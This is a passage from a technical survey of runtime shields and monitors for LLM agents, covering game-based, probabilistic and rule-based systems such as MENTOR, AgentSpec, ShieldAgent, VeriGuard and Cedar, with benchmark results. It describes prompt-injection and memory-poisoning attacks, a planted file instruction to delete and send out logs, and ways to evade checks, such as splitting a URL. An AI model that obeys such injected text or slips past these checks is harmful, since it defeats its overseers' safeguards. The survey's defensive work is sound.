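|---|---|---|
| Start | Free, Held, Approved, Unapproved | Free, Held, Approved, Unapproved |
| 1 | Free, Held, Approved | Free, Held, Approved |
| 2 | Free, Approved | Free, Held, Approved |
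| 3 | Free, Approved | Free, Held, Approved |

Held survives in the last column because the manager might approve, so this test permits the reservation.

For Agent-C's *Before* rules, such as the authentication rule, the two calculations agree because the agent can always comply by stopping. The game changes the result only when part of a call's outcome depends on someone else. In those cases, a refusal may also be a sign of a fault in the workflow. If the agent could get the release approved before reserving the item, it could go from Free to an approved reservation without passing through Held, and the shield would permit that.

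### Lists of safe actions and corrections

Alshiekh and colleagues describe two ways to use the winning region. A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses. A post-posed shield lets the agent choose first and replaces the chosen action only if that action would leave the winning region. The replacement can be any safe action, or the first safe one in a ranking the agent supplies. *Towards Responsible AI*, a 2025 thesis, calls the two kinds pre-shields and post-shields.

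One worked example is a hot water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. The inflow is between 1 and 2 litres per second when the valve is open, and the outflow is between 0 and 1. To limit wear, the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The resulting game has 602 states, and its solution forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres while nothing flows out. A check of only the current level would allow the valve to open at 95 litres, and the wear rule would then forbid closing it when the tank was nearly full.

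Both kinds of shield aim for minimal interference, restricting the agent only where necessary. Alshiekh and colleagues prove this for their construction. For any action the shield forbids, they describe an environment that fits the model and in which, after that action, a violation has a positive probability whatever the agent does next. The real environment may not allow such a violation, so a minimally interfering shield can still be very restrictive if the model is vague.

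Shields that replace forbidden actions with safe ones suit a valve better than a shop's agent. A valve usually has an obvious safe setting, but replacing a forbidden refund with a product search doesn't serve the same purpose. The model's input must also show that the refund did not happen.

### A robot that takes instructions in English

Corrections do suit a robot that has to keep moving. At the KR 2026 conference, Rodríguez and Sánchez, in *SafeTap*, presented a shield for a simulated four-legged robot that takes its instructions in ordinary language. Claude Sonnet 4.5 translates an instruction such as "trot slowly and turn left" into a command of 17 bits. The bits encode which feet touch the ground now and next, the gait, a speed from 0 to 15, and whether the robot turns, crouches or jumps. Another 20 bits describe the terrain, slope, nearest obstacle, wind, battery and any outside disturbance.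 One rule limits the speed to 3 on slippery ground:

$$\mathsf{G}(\mathit{terrain} = \mathit{slippery} \to \mathit{speed} \le 3)$$

Together the 37 bits have about 137 billion possible values at each step, too many to list in a game. *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories* (2024) applies synthesis modulo theories to shields. This method avoids listing the values by treating each comparison in the rules, such as "the terrain is slippery" or "the speed is at most 3", as a yes-or-no proposition. An SMT solver finds which combinations of propositions are possible, and a synthesis program solves the much smaller game over them. When the shield has to correct a command, a function turns the chosen propositions back into bits, for example by setting the speed to 3.

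The shield guarantees that the executed commands obey the safety rules for every sequence of sensor readings the model allows, whatever the language model proposes. It is less clear whether this guarantee extends to rules with "eventually", such as one that requires a speed above 10 to be followed at some point by a speed of at most 5. The shield passes any command that leads to a safe state, and delaying the slowdown by one more step always seems to do so. The guarantee also does not cover whether the robot stays upright, which depends on whether a speed of 3 is slow enough for slippery ground.

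Rodríguez and Sánchez tested four simulated robots in 120 scenarios each. Each scenario lasted 1,000 control steps, or 20 seconds of simulated time, with random changes in terrain, slope and obstacles.

| Source of the instructions | Violations without shield | Violations with shield |
|---|---|---|
| Human operator | 495 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as planner | 560 | 0 |
| The same planner, told why commands were corrected | 356 | 0 |

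Like Agent-C's 100% conformance, the zeros mainly confirm that the implementation works. The more interesting result is that explaining the corrections to the planner cut its repeated unsafe proposals by 59% in longer runs. In a separate test with odd instructions such as "Let's dance like a kangaroo", the shield changed about 7% of the commands and lowered the average speed level from 10.95 to 7.08.

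The shield took about 0.1 of the 20 milliseconds available per step to look up the right response. The language model's reported time of 3.6 milliseconds is far shorter than hosted models of this size normally take, so the comparison between the two is doubtful, but the lookup is clearly fast. All the tests ran in simulation, and the researchers list sensor noise and the physics of foot contact among the problems they still have to solve on a real robot.

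### MENTOR: a game built from a manual

MENTOR, by Anand and colleagues, applies game-based shielding to tool-using agents. Its running example is a business travel manual that requires the agent to check the distance before booking, forbids flights under 500 km, and requires a successful booking before the agent finishes. MENTOR compiles the temporal rules into a game in which the agent chooses tool calls and the environment chooses their results. It then marks which calls in each state are unsafe and which make progress towards an unmet requirement.

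Anand and colleagues use these marks in two ways. The prompt shield blocks an unsafe call and returns the rule it would break and a call the agent could make instead. The token shield needs access to an open model's probabilities. It sets to zero the probability of tokens that lead only to unsafe tool names, and raises the probability of tokens that lead to progress. It still checks the finished call, because two arguments can each be acceptable but break a rule together.

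The paper describes unsafe calls in two ways, which give different results for the reservation example. Under the first, a call is unsafe if no compliant way to finish remains, which is the satisfiability test again. Under the second, a call is unsafe if it makes a violation unavoidable in the game, which would rule out the reservation if the environment is treated as a true opponent. But a true opponent could also refuse every flight and train booking, so no agent could guarantee the trip. MENTOR's travel example therefore works only if bookings eventually succeed.

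The main measure in the tests was pass^5, the share of tasks completed in all five runs. On airline tasks adapted from τ²-bench, the prompt shield raised pass^5 from 34% to 61% for GPT-5.4 mini and from 55% to 64% for Claude Haiku 4.5. On the retail tasks, pass^5 rose from 21% to 40% for GPT-5.4 mini, but only from 23% to 26% for Claude Haiku 4.5, which is within the margin of error. The largest gain was on healthcare tasks from another benchmark, AgentOrca, where the small open model Llama 3.1 went from 0% to 85%.

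These results also depend on parts of the system outside the game. Claude Opus 5 wrote the formal rules from the manuals, and a smaller language model turned task descriptions and free-text results into facts the shield could use. Either model could introduce errors. On the benchmark that includes the airline and retail tasks, the shield also stopped enforcing unfinished duties after 25 calls.

### Accepting a small risk

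If the warehouse manager approves 98% of requests, a shop may prefer to allow reservations and accept an occasional missed deadline. A probabilistic shield makes this possible by replacing the game with a Markov decision process, in which the agent chooses an action and fixed probabilities determine the next state. TEMPESTPY, the tool in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), computes the risk of each action from such a model, and the user sets the probability threshold that the shield enforces. The user can also replace probabilities with an opponent's choices to get worst-case guarantees.

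One common way to define an action's risk is to assume that the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. With $V(s)$ the risk in state $s$, equal to 1 once a violation has occurred,

$$\mathrm{risk}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \min_a \mathrm{risk}(s,a)$$

Reserving the item then has a risk of 2%, so a threshold of 5% per action permits it. The threshold also permits each later reservation with the same risk, so a limit on each action doesn't limit the risk of a whole run. Over 50 reservations, the chance of at least one missed deadline is $1 - 0.98^{50}$, or about 64%.

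Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, bound the risk of a whole task. They assume the worst about the agent as well. If $D(s)$ is the set of calls the shield permits in state $s$, the risk with $k$ calls left is

$$V_k(s) = \max_{a \in D(s)} \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{k-1}(s')$$

Because the bound is on the maximum risk, it holds for any agent that makes only permitted calls, including one trying to cause harm. The program starts with a shield that permits every call and removes calls until the risk at the start of a run is within the budget. The true probabilities are unknown, so the program uses the worst ones consistent with logs of earlier runs, and the bound therefore holds with a stated statistical confidence.

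The HALT action is always available. It hands control to a human and is assumed to end the task safely. If the reservation game had this action, an agent without approval could call the manager's supervisor and stop, so the shield would not need to block the reservation. Whether halting is safe depends on the shop, since the item may stay reserved until the human deals with it.

The bound can be quite loose. On a test grid with known true probabilities, the shield's certified upper bound on risk was 7.2%, while the worst possible agent had a risk of 0.9%.

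Baheri and Wei's second test used a simulated file system, where an agent had to make an authorised change in a protected directory. The logs came from a careful scripted agent and contained no harmful runs. A simpler shield treated the observed frequencies as exact, so it gave unseen dangers a probability of zero and certified the system as perfectly safe. A hostile agent then caused harm every time. Baheri and Wei's shield allows for every possible outcome of an action that the logs don't cover. It stopped the same attacks while forbidding only 4.2% of the combinations of state and call.

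They then ran three small Qwen2.5 models, released in 2024, behind this shield. In 39 of each model's 150 runs, a file contained a hostile instruction to delete the production logs and send them out. The table gives the results at temperature 0, as percentages of runs.

| Model | Unsafe, no shield | Unsafe, shield | Task done, no shield | Task done, shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 70.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
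| Qwen2.5-3B | 78.7 | 0 | 3.3 | 38.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.7 | 0 | 55.3 | 55.3 |

The 7B model caused harm only when attacked, and the shield prevented this harm by blocking the deletion. The 3B model tended to change permissions before getting confirmation. When the shield blocked that call and prompted the model for another, it often got confirmation and finished the task. The 1.5B model always started with the same forbidden call and never completed a task. Across all seven agents, none of the 1,050 shielded runs was unsafe, so their average rate of unsafe runs in this one environment is below 0.29% with 95% confidence.

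### The model and its size

Unlike a monitor, every shield in this section needs a model of the environment, and that model must include everything the environment might do. If the manager can withdraw an approval but the reservation game leaves this out, the shield will treat Approved as safe when it isn't. In Alshiekh and colleagues' construction, the agent automatically wins the game once the environment does something outside the model, so the guarantee no longer applies from then on. If the model instead includes every imaginable outcome, the starting state may drop out of the winning region, and then no shield exists for that specification.

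Baheri and Wei's model must also record every fact that affects what happens next, which in the file system includes whether the agent has confirmation. When they deliberately left confirmation out, a statistical test on the logs found a problem in four of the seven state-call combinations it could examine. They note that passing the test would not prove the model correct. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) deals with the case where nobody supplies a model.

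The other difficulty is the size of the game. Solving a safety game takes time proportional to the number of its states and transitions, but the number of states can double with every yes-or-no fact the state has to include, such as whether a particular customer has authenticated. Rodríguez and Sánchez keep their game small by leaving out route planning and most of the physics, which is also why they build a shield rather than a complete controller for the robot.

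MENTOR instead tracks each travel route separately, so a Toronto–Chicago distance check doesn't count for Toronto–Montreal, and each game stays small however many routes there are. This works as long as winning one game doesn't prevent the agent from winning another. If a shop's agent holds two approved reservations that are both due at the next call, it can release either item to win that item's game, but it can make only one call, so it will miss the other deadline.

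## Rule-based shields for LLM agents

Unlike game-based shields, rule-based shields don't need a model of the environment. They compare each proposed action with a list of rules and intervene when one applies. But they don't look ahead, so unless a rule forbids it, they would allow the agent to make a reservation that it may be unable to release later.

A rule-based shield can fail by evaluating a rule incorrectly or by evaluating it on false facts. Using ordinary code to evaluate the rules can largely prevent the first error. The second depends on where the shield gets its facts, which is the main difference between the systems below.

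### AgentSpec: trigger, predicate and enforcement

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, define a small language for such rules. Each rule names an event, the conditions to check when it occurs, and what to do if all of them hold. The two shop rules could look like this:

```
rule @authenticate_first
trigger read_order
check
    !owner_authenticated
enforce
    llm_self_examine
end

rule @refund_destination
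trigger refund
check
    !to_original_method
    !to_existing_gift_card
enforce
    stop
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not", so the refund rule applies when the destination is neither the original payment method nor a gift card the customer already has.

The language has no temporal operators, so a Python function, `owner_authenticated`, handles the part of the authentication rule that concerns earlier calls. It receives the user's request and the trace. For the shop, it would look up the order's owner and search the trace for a successful authentication of that person. If Mia has authenticated and the agent proposes to read Noah's order, the function returns false and the rule applies. Python can easily express this link between customer and order, but the developer has to write the temporal logic correctly by hand.

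Four enforcement actions are available:

- `stop` ends the run.
- `user_inspection` pauses the run and asks the user whether to continue.
- `invoke_action` runs an action that the developer chose in advance.
- `llm_self_examine` informs the model that it is about to break a rule and asks it for a different action.

Using `stop` to enforce the authentication rule would end the whole conversation over a lookup that would have been fine one step later. Wang and colleagues illustrate `user_inspection` with an agent that asks the user before it sends $100 to anyone outside the user's family. This check works because the money belongs to the user. But in the shop, the user is the customer who wants the PayPal refund and will presumably approve it.

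AgentSpec can also check rules when the agent tries to finish, so it can enforce the shop's email rule, which a shield that only blocks calls cannot do. A rule with the trigger `agent_finish` could check whether a refund lacks its confirmation email and use `invoke_action` to send one.

Almost all of this is deterministic. Ordinary code detects the event, evaluates the conditions and carries out `stop` or `invoke_action`. The exception is `llm_self_examine`, where a language model chooses the replacement action. The formal definition of the rule language doesn't include a second check of that replacement before it runs.

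### AgentSpec's results

Wang and colleagues tested a code-writing agent on RedCode-Exec, which has 30 risky instructions in each of 25 categories. The agent tried to run a program in 422 of the 750 cases. The rules they wrote for these categories flagged 333 of those programs, or 79%.

The figure of over 90% in the paper's abstract fits if one leaves out two categories. In those, the agent's programs didn't contain the flaw the instruction had asked for, so the rules had nothing to catch. In the remaining categories, the rules flagged 333 of 364 programs, or 91%. Of the 31 misses, 22 were side-channel vulnerabilities.

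The researchers also acted as the user who inspects flagged programs, and let 58 of the 333 run because they were harmless. All the instructions in RedCode-Exec are risky, so the test doesn't show how often the rules would interrupt ordinary programming. Some of the conditions are easy to evade. One checks whether a program requests a web address outside an approved list, and an agent might get past it by assembling the address from pieces. Wang and colleagues call this check a sufficient first safeguard and note that analysing how data flows through the program would be more accurate.

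The household tests used SafeAgentBench, where a simulated robot receives instructions such as to fill a mug with water and pour it onto a laptop. Without rules, the agent completed up to 79% of the hazardous tasks in a category. With rules, it completed none in any of the ten categories, while its success on safe tasks fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. One rule, which covered 96 of the 250 hazardous scenarios, stops the robot from pouring a liquid unless the target is on a list of things that may get wet, such as houseplants. Because the list names what is allowed, the rule also stops the robot from pouring liquid onto objects that nobody thought of.

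In the driving tests, the vehicle obeyed the rules in all eight scenarios, which covered violations such as running a red light and speeding in fog. This is weak evidence about LLM agents, because the tests used Apollo, a driving software stack, and took their rules from an earlier project on the same scenarios. The tests mainly show that AgentSpec can express such rules.

Evaluating the conditions took 1 to 3 milliseconds on average, compared with 10 to 25 seconds for a whole run of the household or code agent. Waiting for a user's reply or a model's self-examination adds to this time.

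Dantas and colleagues rate the study as having a moderate risk of bias and group it with papers that use curated benchmarks and lack independent replication. In Kamath and colleagues' τ-bench tests, AgentSpec raised conformance but didn't guarantee it.

### Rules written by o1

Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1, a leading model at the time, write the rules and the Python functions behind them.

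| Agent | Rules | Example cases in the prompt | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 25 | 75 | 87.3% of risky cases caught |
| Household | 10 | 25 | 95.6% precision, 71.0% recall |
| Driving | 6 | 0 | violations prevented in 5 of 8 scenarios |

The paper describes the household result of 95.6% both as precision (the share of blocked actions that were hazardous) and as the share of hazardous cases that the rules caught. The second quantity is normally called recall, which the paper reports as 71.0%. If the usual definitions apply, the rules missed about 29% of the hazards.

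The paper gives examples of cases the rules missed. A rule about lit candles didn't check whether the robot was holding one, and a rule about heating didn't cover the danger of putting a kettle full of wine on a stove. For the code agent, o1 tended to protect only the files named in its examples and not similar ones in the same directory.

Other rules were too strict. For example, o1 turned the instruction not to pour liquids with unsafe results into a rule that banned all pouring, including onto houseplants. Its collision rule made the car stop abruptly for any obstacle within five metres, whereas the hand-written rule adjusts the following and overtaking distances when a vehicle ahead is within ten metres.

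A person reviewing the rules would quickly notice a total ban on pouring. A file missing from a rule is harder to spot, because the reviewer has to think of it themselves. Once the rules are in place, the check runs without a model, but the code repeats o1's mistakes every time.

### ShieldAgent: from a policy document to weighted rules

Some conditions are hard to write as a Python function. A social network may forbid an agent from posting private or abusive material, and no database records whether a new post is abusive. ShieldAgent uses language models both to write the rules and to judge such conditions. *ShieldAgent* describes a version for agents that operate websites, which prepares its rules in five steps:

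1. GPT-4o splits the policy documents into individual policies, each with its scope, its defined terms and a reference to the source.
2. GPT-4o translates each policy into LTL rules over yes-or-no facts. One rule from GitLab's handbook is that if data are confidential and the user lacks authorisation, the agent must not delete them.
3. GPT-4o rewrites vague or compound rules, then merges duplicates, and repeats this until nothing changes or the budget runs out. To find vague rules, a program compares the descriptions of the facts, on the assumption that a specific description resembles few others.
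4. A clustering program groups the rules by action. The rules for one action form a "circuit", so a deletion requires checking only the circuit for deletions.
5. Training gives each rule a weight.

People may correct the rules before use, but the method doesn't require it.

When the agent proposes an action, ShieldAgent retrieves the matching circuit and plans how to establish each fact. It can search the agent's history, ask a model a yes-or-no question, or call a content-moderation service. Two small vision-language models, trained for this purpose, handle the searches and yes-or-no questions. A generated program then checks each rule against these facts.

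The final verdict compares two situations that differ only in whether the agent takes the action. Let $a = 1$ mean that it does and $a = 0$ that it doesn't, and let $v$ be the established facts. Each rule $r$ has a weight $\theta_r$, and

$$P(a \mid v) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\!\Big(\sum_{r\ \text{satisfied by}\ (a,v)} \theta_r\Big)$$

where $Z$ makes the two probabilities add up to 1. ShieldAgent labels the action safe if

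$$P(1 \mid v) - P(0 \mid v) \ge \varepsilon$$

for a threshold $\varepsilon$ that the user sets.

Suppose the shop's refund circuit has three rules, with invented weights:

- If nobody has authenticated, make no refund (weight 3).
- If the destination isn't permitted, make no refund (weight 1.5).
- If the reason for the return is unclear, make no refund (weight 0.2).

With a threshold of −0.2, the results are:

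| Established facts | Sum with refund | Sum without | $P(1 \mid v)$ | $P(0 \mid v)$ | Difference | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| everything in order | 4.7 | 4.7 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 | safe |
| reason unclear | 4.5 | 4.7 | 0.450 | 0.550 | −0.100 | safe |
| destination not permitted | 3.2 | 4.7 | 0.182 | 0.818 | −0.635 | unsafe |
| nobody authenticated | 1.7 | 4.7 | 0.047 | 0.953 | −0.905 | unsafe |

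Doing nothing satisfies every prohibition, so the sum without the refund is always 4.7 and the difference is never above zero. A positive threshold would therefore block every refund. At a threshold of zero, any broken rule would block the refund, whatever the weights. For a circuit made up of prohibitions, the weights matter only if the threshold is negative, and the shield then permits some violations. In the second row, ShieldAgent would report a broken rule and still label the refund safe. A circuit may also contain rules that call for an action, which can push the difference above zero.

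The developers want this flexibility because some of the extracted rules are wrong or unimportant, and enforcing all of them strictly would cause many false alarms. Training adjusts the weights on labelled examples. With $y = 1$ for a safe action and $y = -1$ for an unsafe one, it minimises the average of

$$\max\big(0,\ -y\,[P(1 \mid v) - P(0 \mid v)]\big)$$

If a rule objects to an action that the data label safe, this loss is positive, and training lowers the rule's weight.

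Some extracted rules only relate facts to one another, such as the rule that private data belong to GitLab's "red" category. The paper presents these rules as protection against misjudged facts. But in the formula as written, such a rule adds the same amount to both sums and cancels out.

### Why a verdict from judged facts is not a proof

Suppose the agent proposes a refund to PayPal, and the model that judges the destination mistakes PayPal for Mia's original payment method. The calculation then uses the first row of the table instead of the third and labels the refund safe. As in Winston and colleagues' solver check, one false fact can make the verdict wrong even when every later step is correct.

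Agent-C's guarantee depends on its lookups returning correct values, which an engineer can check once. In ShieldAgent, a model judges the facts again for every action, so it has no comparable condition to check. If a verdict needs five facts and the model gets each one right 98% of the time, independently, it gets all five right only about 90% of the time.

Attackers can also target the judge. Hidden instructions in a web page may mislead both the agent and the judge, because the judge reads the same page as evidence.

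The logical part is still useful because ShieldAgent lists the broken rules with an explanation, so a person can see which fact led to a verdict and check it. A single "unsafe" from a language model is harder to audit. For conditions such as whether a post is abusive, a judgment may also be the best evidence available.

### ShieldAgent-Bench

Because the verdicts aren't proofs, their accuracy has to be measured with tests, and ShieldAgent introduces a benchmark for this. It contains 960 instructions with a possible safety problem for six web environments: a shop, a content management system, a Reddit-like forum, GitLab, maps and customer-relationship software. The benchmark includes recordings of a web agent following the policies and of the same agent violating them under attack. One attack plants malicious examples in the agent's memory, and the other manipulates the web page. Human annotators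 reviewed the label of every recording and the list of broken rules.

The breakdown by environment lists 1,555 safe and 1,555 unsafe recordings, although the paper's text describes all 3,110 as unsafe. The violations fall into seven categories, including forbidden access, invented information and actions with delayed consequences, such as repeated failed logins that lock an account.

The comparison had three other methods: GPT-4o with the whole policy in one prompt, GPT-4o checking the rules one at a time, and GuardAgent, an earlier guard that writes checking code. These are averages over the two attacks:

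| | One prompt | Rule by rule | GuardAgent | ShieldAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 74.6% | 81.8% | 83.1% | 91.1% |
| Safe runs flagged | 7.1% | 16.6% | 12.5% | 4.8% |
| Broken rules identified | 31.5% | 72.0% | 63.0% | 90.1% |
| GPT-4o queries per run | 1 | 29.3 | 14.2 | 10.4 |
| Seconds per run | 6.5 | 77.7 | 60.5 | 32.5 |

If half of the test runs were safe, as the breakdown suggests, ShieldAgent missed about 13% of the unsafe ones and the single prompt missed about 44%. The rule-by-rule method flagged more safe runs than any other method. It raises an alarm whenever GPT-4o labels any rule as broken, so each additional rule is another chance for a false alarm.

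The paper's headline savings of 64.7% fewer queries and 58.2% less time are relative to the rule-by-rule method. Compared with GuardAgent, ShieldAgent uses about 27% fewer queries and 46% less time, but it takes five times as long as a single prompt. The query count excludes calls to the two small models that ShieldAgent runs itself.

ShieldAgent was also the most accurate method on three existing benchmarks, scoring between 86.9% and 94.1%. The original benchmarks contained only tasks, so the developers had to add policies and recorded runs. The results for one benchmark, AgentHarm, are hard to rely on because, according to an appendix caption, the numbers "have been slightly perturbed" by 0.1, with no reason given.

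In a live test, ShieldAgent checked each step a web agent took and gave the agent feedback. The share of completed tasks that followed the policy rose from 46.8% to 65.3% in the shop and from 22.8% to 50.7% on GitLab, so about half of the completed GitLab tasks still broke the policy. GPT-4o and the web agent date from 2024, and newer models would probably judge the facts better.

### VeriGuard: proving the policy code

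VeriGuard moves the logic into a program and proves the program correct before the agent runs. Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, start from a security request in English and a description of the agent. A language model writes a Python function that decides whether to allow an action, and separately writes a contract for that function. For the shop's refunds, the function might be:

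```
def may_refund(customer, owner, destination, original, gift_cards):
    return customer == owner and (
        destination == original or destination in gift_cards)
```

The contract consists of preconditions, which must hold before the function runs, and postconditions, which must hold when it finishes. Together they form a Hoare triple:

$$\{C_{\mathrm{pre}}\}\ p\ \{C_{\mathrm{post}}\}$$

If the program $p$ starts in a state where $C_{\mathrm{pre}}$ is true, it terminates in a state where $C_{\mathrm{post}}$ is true. Here the precondition could be that `customer` isn't blank, and the postcondition could be that the function returns "true" only if the customer owns the order and the destination is permitted.

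Before the proof, a model looks for ambiguities in the request and asks the user about them. If no user is available, it picks the most plausible reading. A model also writes unit tests for the function. Then Nagini, a verifier for Python programs, tries to prove that the function meets its contract. If a test or the proof fails, the model receives the error and revises its work, up to a fixed number of rounds.

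A successful proof covers every combination of arguments that meets the precondition, which no set of tests can do. But the contract has to be right. A function that always returns "false" would also satisfy the postcondition above, because it never allows a forbidden refund. To exclude that function, the contract would have to require "true" exactly when both conditions hold. As with *interwhen*, the proof also can't reveal a misreading of the English request. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on the user confirming that the contract matches their intent.

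At runtime, another language-model call reads the agent's prompt, output and context and fills in the arguments of the function, which then decides deterministically. Miculicich and colleagues chose a model for this step because the agent's data may be unstructured and fixed parsing code would be less flexible. Using a model here gives VeriGuard the same weakness as ShieldAgent. If Mia writes "send it to my usual PayPal account" and the model enters that account as `original`, the function returns "true", as it was proved to do for that input.

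The identity check also wrongly passes if the model finds neither the customer nor the owner and leaves both blank, because the two values are then equal. The precondition excludes blank customers from the proof but doesn't stop the model from passing one to the function, so the shop would need an extra check at runtime.

### VeriGuard's experiments

The main test used Agent Security Bench, which attacks ten agents through their prompts, their tools' results, their memory and hidden triggers in their plans. The researchers also tested a plain guardrail, a language model that receives the same information as VeriGuard and judges directly whether an action complies. Both reduced the success rate of the attacks to 0% with all four models, from averages between 50% and 64% without a defence. They differed in how many of the users' own tasks the agents completed:

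| Model | No defence | Plain guardrail | VeriGuard | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42.1% | 40.2% | 63.3% | 61.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.7% | 51.5% | 67.3% | 76.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 43.1% | 44.6% | 57.1% | 70.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 89.0% | 68.3% | 85.1% | 99.8% |

VeriGuard's advantage over the plain guardrail may have little to do with the proof. In its best setting, VeriGuard blocks the suspicious tool call and asks the agent for a new plan. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, blocking the call without asking for a new plan gave 44.6% task success, and blocking the agent's whole action gave 38.1%, both close to the plain guardrail's 40.2%. Asking for a new plan without blocking anything raised task success to 62.1%, but 11.9% of attacks then succeeded.

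A further experiment added VeriGuard's components one at a time. The first version of the policy code reduced attack success from 53.5% to about 10%, and the checks before the formal proof reduced it to 0%. That left no successful attacks for the proof to prevent, so this benchmark can't measure the proof's benefit. Any benefit would have to come from rare cases that the tests and attacks don't cover.

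Two other benchmarks test access control. In EICU-AC, an agent answers questions about intensive-care patients, and each user's role determines which data they may see. VeriGuard made the right decision in every case, compared with 81.0% for hard-coded rules and 98.7% for GuardAgent. Mind2Web-SC forbids certain users from taking certain actions on the web. VeriGuard's accuracy there was between 95.1% and 97.2%, slightly below the 98.4% of AGrail, a guard that learns from earlier decisions. The figures for the other methods come from earlier papers. The paper's text states that VeriGuard blocked every violation on both benchmarks, but its recall on Mind2Web-SC was 99% with two of the three models.

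### Cedar: analysing the rule set in advance

AWS, Amazon's cloud division, offers customers a rule-based shield whose rules a solver can analyse. The rules are written in Cedar, an access-control language that AWS released as open source in 2023. According to *Introducing Cedar, an open-source language for access control* (2023), AWS engineers built a formal model of the engine that evaluates the rules and proved safety and correctness properties of this model. They tested, but did not prove, that the actual program behaves like the model.

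In March 2026, AWS made Cedar rules generally available for agents on its AgentCore platform (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). A gateway between the agent and its tools checks every call against these rules. It allows a call only if at least one "permit" rule matches and no "forbid" rule does, so any call the rules don't mention is blocked.

Cedar has no loops and stores no state, which makes it much less expressive than the Python functions in AgentSpec but easier to analyse. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains how an analysis program turns the rules into formulas and looks for mistakes before any agent runs. In one example, a rule permits refunds below $100 for gold customers, and another forbids refunds below $500 for gold and platinum customers. With $x$ as the amount, a gold customer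 can get a refund under the first rule only if

$$x < 100 \ \land\ \neg(x < 500)$$

is satisfiable. It isn't, so the permission has no effect. The analysis also finds rules that can never apply, such as one for customers who are both gold and platinum, and rules that allow everything.

The analysis can also compare two versions of the rules. In another example, a shop excludes limited-edition products from bulk discounts, and someone changes the exception to cover only limited-edition orders of more than 200 items. The analysis reports that the new version is more permissive, even though it is longer and looks stricter. An order for 73 limited-edition items, for instance, now gets the discount. This comparison is the equivalence check for translated policies, applied to rules about single calls rather than whole traces.

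AWS also uses the solver's analysis to correct rules that a language model has translated from English into Cedar. A validator confirms that the rules refer to real tools and arguments. AWS states that this process makes the translations significantly more accurate but gives no figures. A sensible rule that differs from what the company meant would still pass these checks.

Cedar also needs facts. The customer's tier comes from a signed login token, which the language model can't change, but the arguments of the call come from the model. This is harmless for some arguments. If the model enters a refund of $80, the tool pays $80, so a limit on the amount works regardless of the model's reasoning.

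A rule is less reliable when it checks an argument that describes the world, because the model can get that argument wrong. One of AWS's examples forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order date, but takes that date from the call's arguments. If the model enters the wrong date, the rule can allow a refund that is too late, unless the tool checks the date itself. It would be safer to look up the date in the order database, as Agent-C does with its facts.

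Because Cedar stores no state, a standard Cedar rule can check only the current call and cannot express "no access before authentication". A shop can partly avoid the problem by having customers log in before the chat, so that the token identifies them. In August 2026 AWS released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose rules can refer to earlier tool calls, according to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026). AWS's *Temporal policies* says that a company can first run such rules in a mode that only logs what they would have decided, which is an easy way to find rules that block too much.

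AWS released a preview of a newer service, Greenlight, in December 2026. A language model drafts rules from a company's procedures, security standards and logs of earlier tool calls, and a solver flags conflicts between the rules. Before accepting a change, the company can see which recorded calls the change would have blocked, according to Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026). Delta Air Lines plans to use the service to check that its agents follow airline policy. AWS cautions that the proofs apply only to the rules and system that the customer has specified and modelled, according to Computertrends' *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí*.

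## Predicting violations with probabilistic model checking

A rule-based shield intervenes when the agent is about to break a rule, which may be too late to prevent the violation. Suppose a household robot must not stay out of the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. After nine minutes it may be on the porch carrying a heavy parcel, not yet in violation but unable to get back in time. A monitor that estimated the risk of a violation could have sent it back after two minutes.

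*Formal Methods Meet LLMs* defines a predictive monitor as a program that reads the history so far and returns the probability that some pattern, such as a violation, appears in the current step or the next $k$ steps. The definition does not specify how to compute this probability. *ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025) learns a Markov chain from recorded runs and applies probabilistic model checking to it. ProbGuard comes from the group behind AgentSpec, and its first version was called Pro2Guard.

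### From recorded runs to a probability

ProbGuard works in five steps:

1. An expert chooses yes-or-no facts, called predicates, that matter to the safety rule. For the stove they are "the stove is on", "the agent is in the kitchen" and "the time away has reached the limit". Their values at one moment form a symbolic state, such as (yes, no, no). The expert also lists impossible transitions. A car that has crashed, for example, can't go on to reach its destination.
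2. The agent performs the task many times, and a program counts how often each symbolic state follows each other one. In the published stove example, 31 of the 184 transitions out of "in the kitchen, stove off" led to "stove on", which gives a probability of 16.85%.
3. Smoothing fills the gaps in these counts.
4. PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, computes the probability of never reaching an unsafe state from each symbolic state.
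5. While the agent runs, the monitor converts the current situation into a symbolic state, looks up its probability, and intervenes if the probability is below a threshold $\theta$. A higher threshold therefore makes the monitor stricter.

Smoothing is necessary because a transition that never occurred in the recorded runs may still be possible. If $n_{ij}$ is the number of transitions from state $i$ to state $j$, $n_i$ the number of all transitions out of state $i$, and $k_i$ the number of possible next states, the estimate is

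$$\hat P(j \mid i) = \frac{n_{ij} + 1}{n_i + k_i}$$

for possible transitions and zero for impossible ones. Suppose the robot left the kitchen nine times with the stove on and always came back. The raw counts would put the probability of a fire at zero. With two possible next states, smoothing makes it 1/11, or about 9%. With so little data, the 9% comes entirely from the added count.

The query for PRISM, in PCTL, is

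$$\mathsf{P}_{=?}\,[\,\mathsf{G}\,\neg\mathit{unsafe}\,]$$

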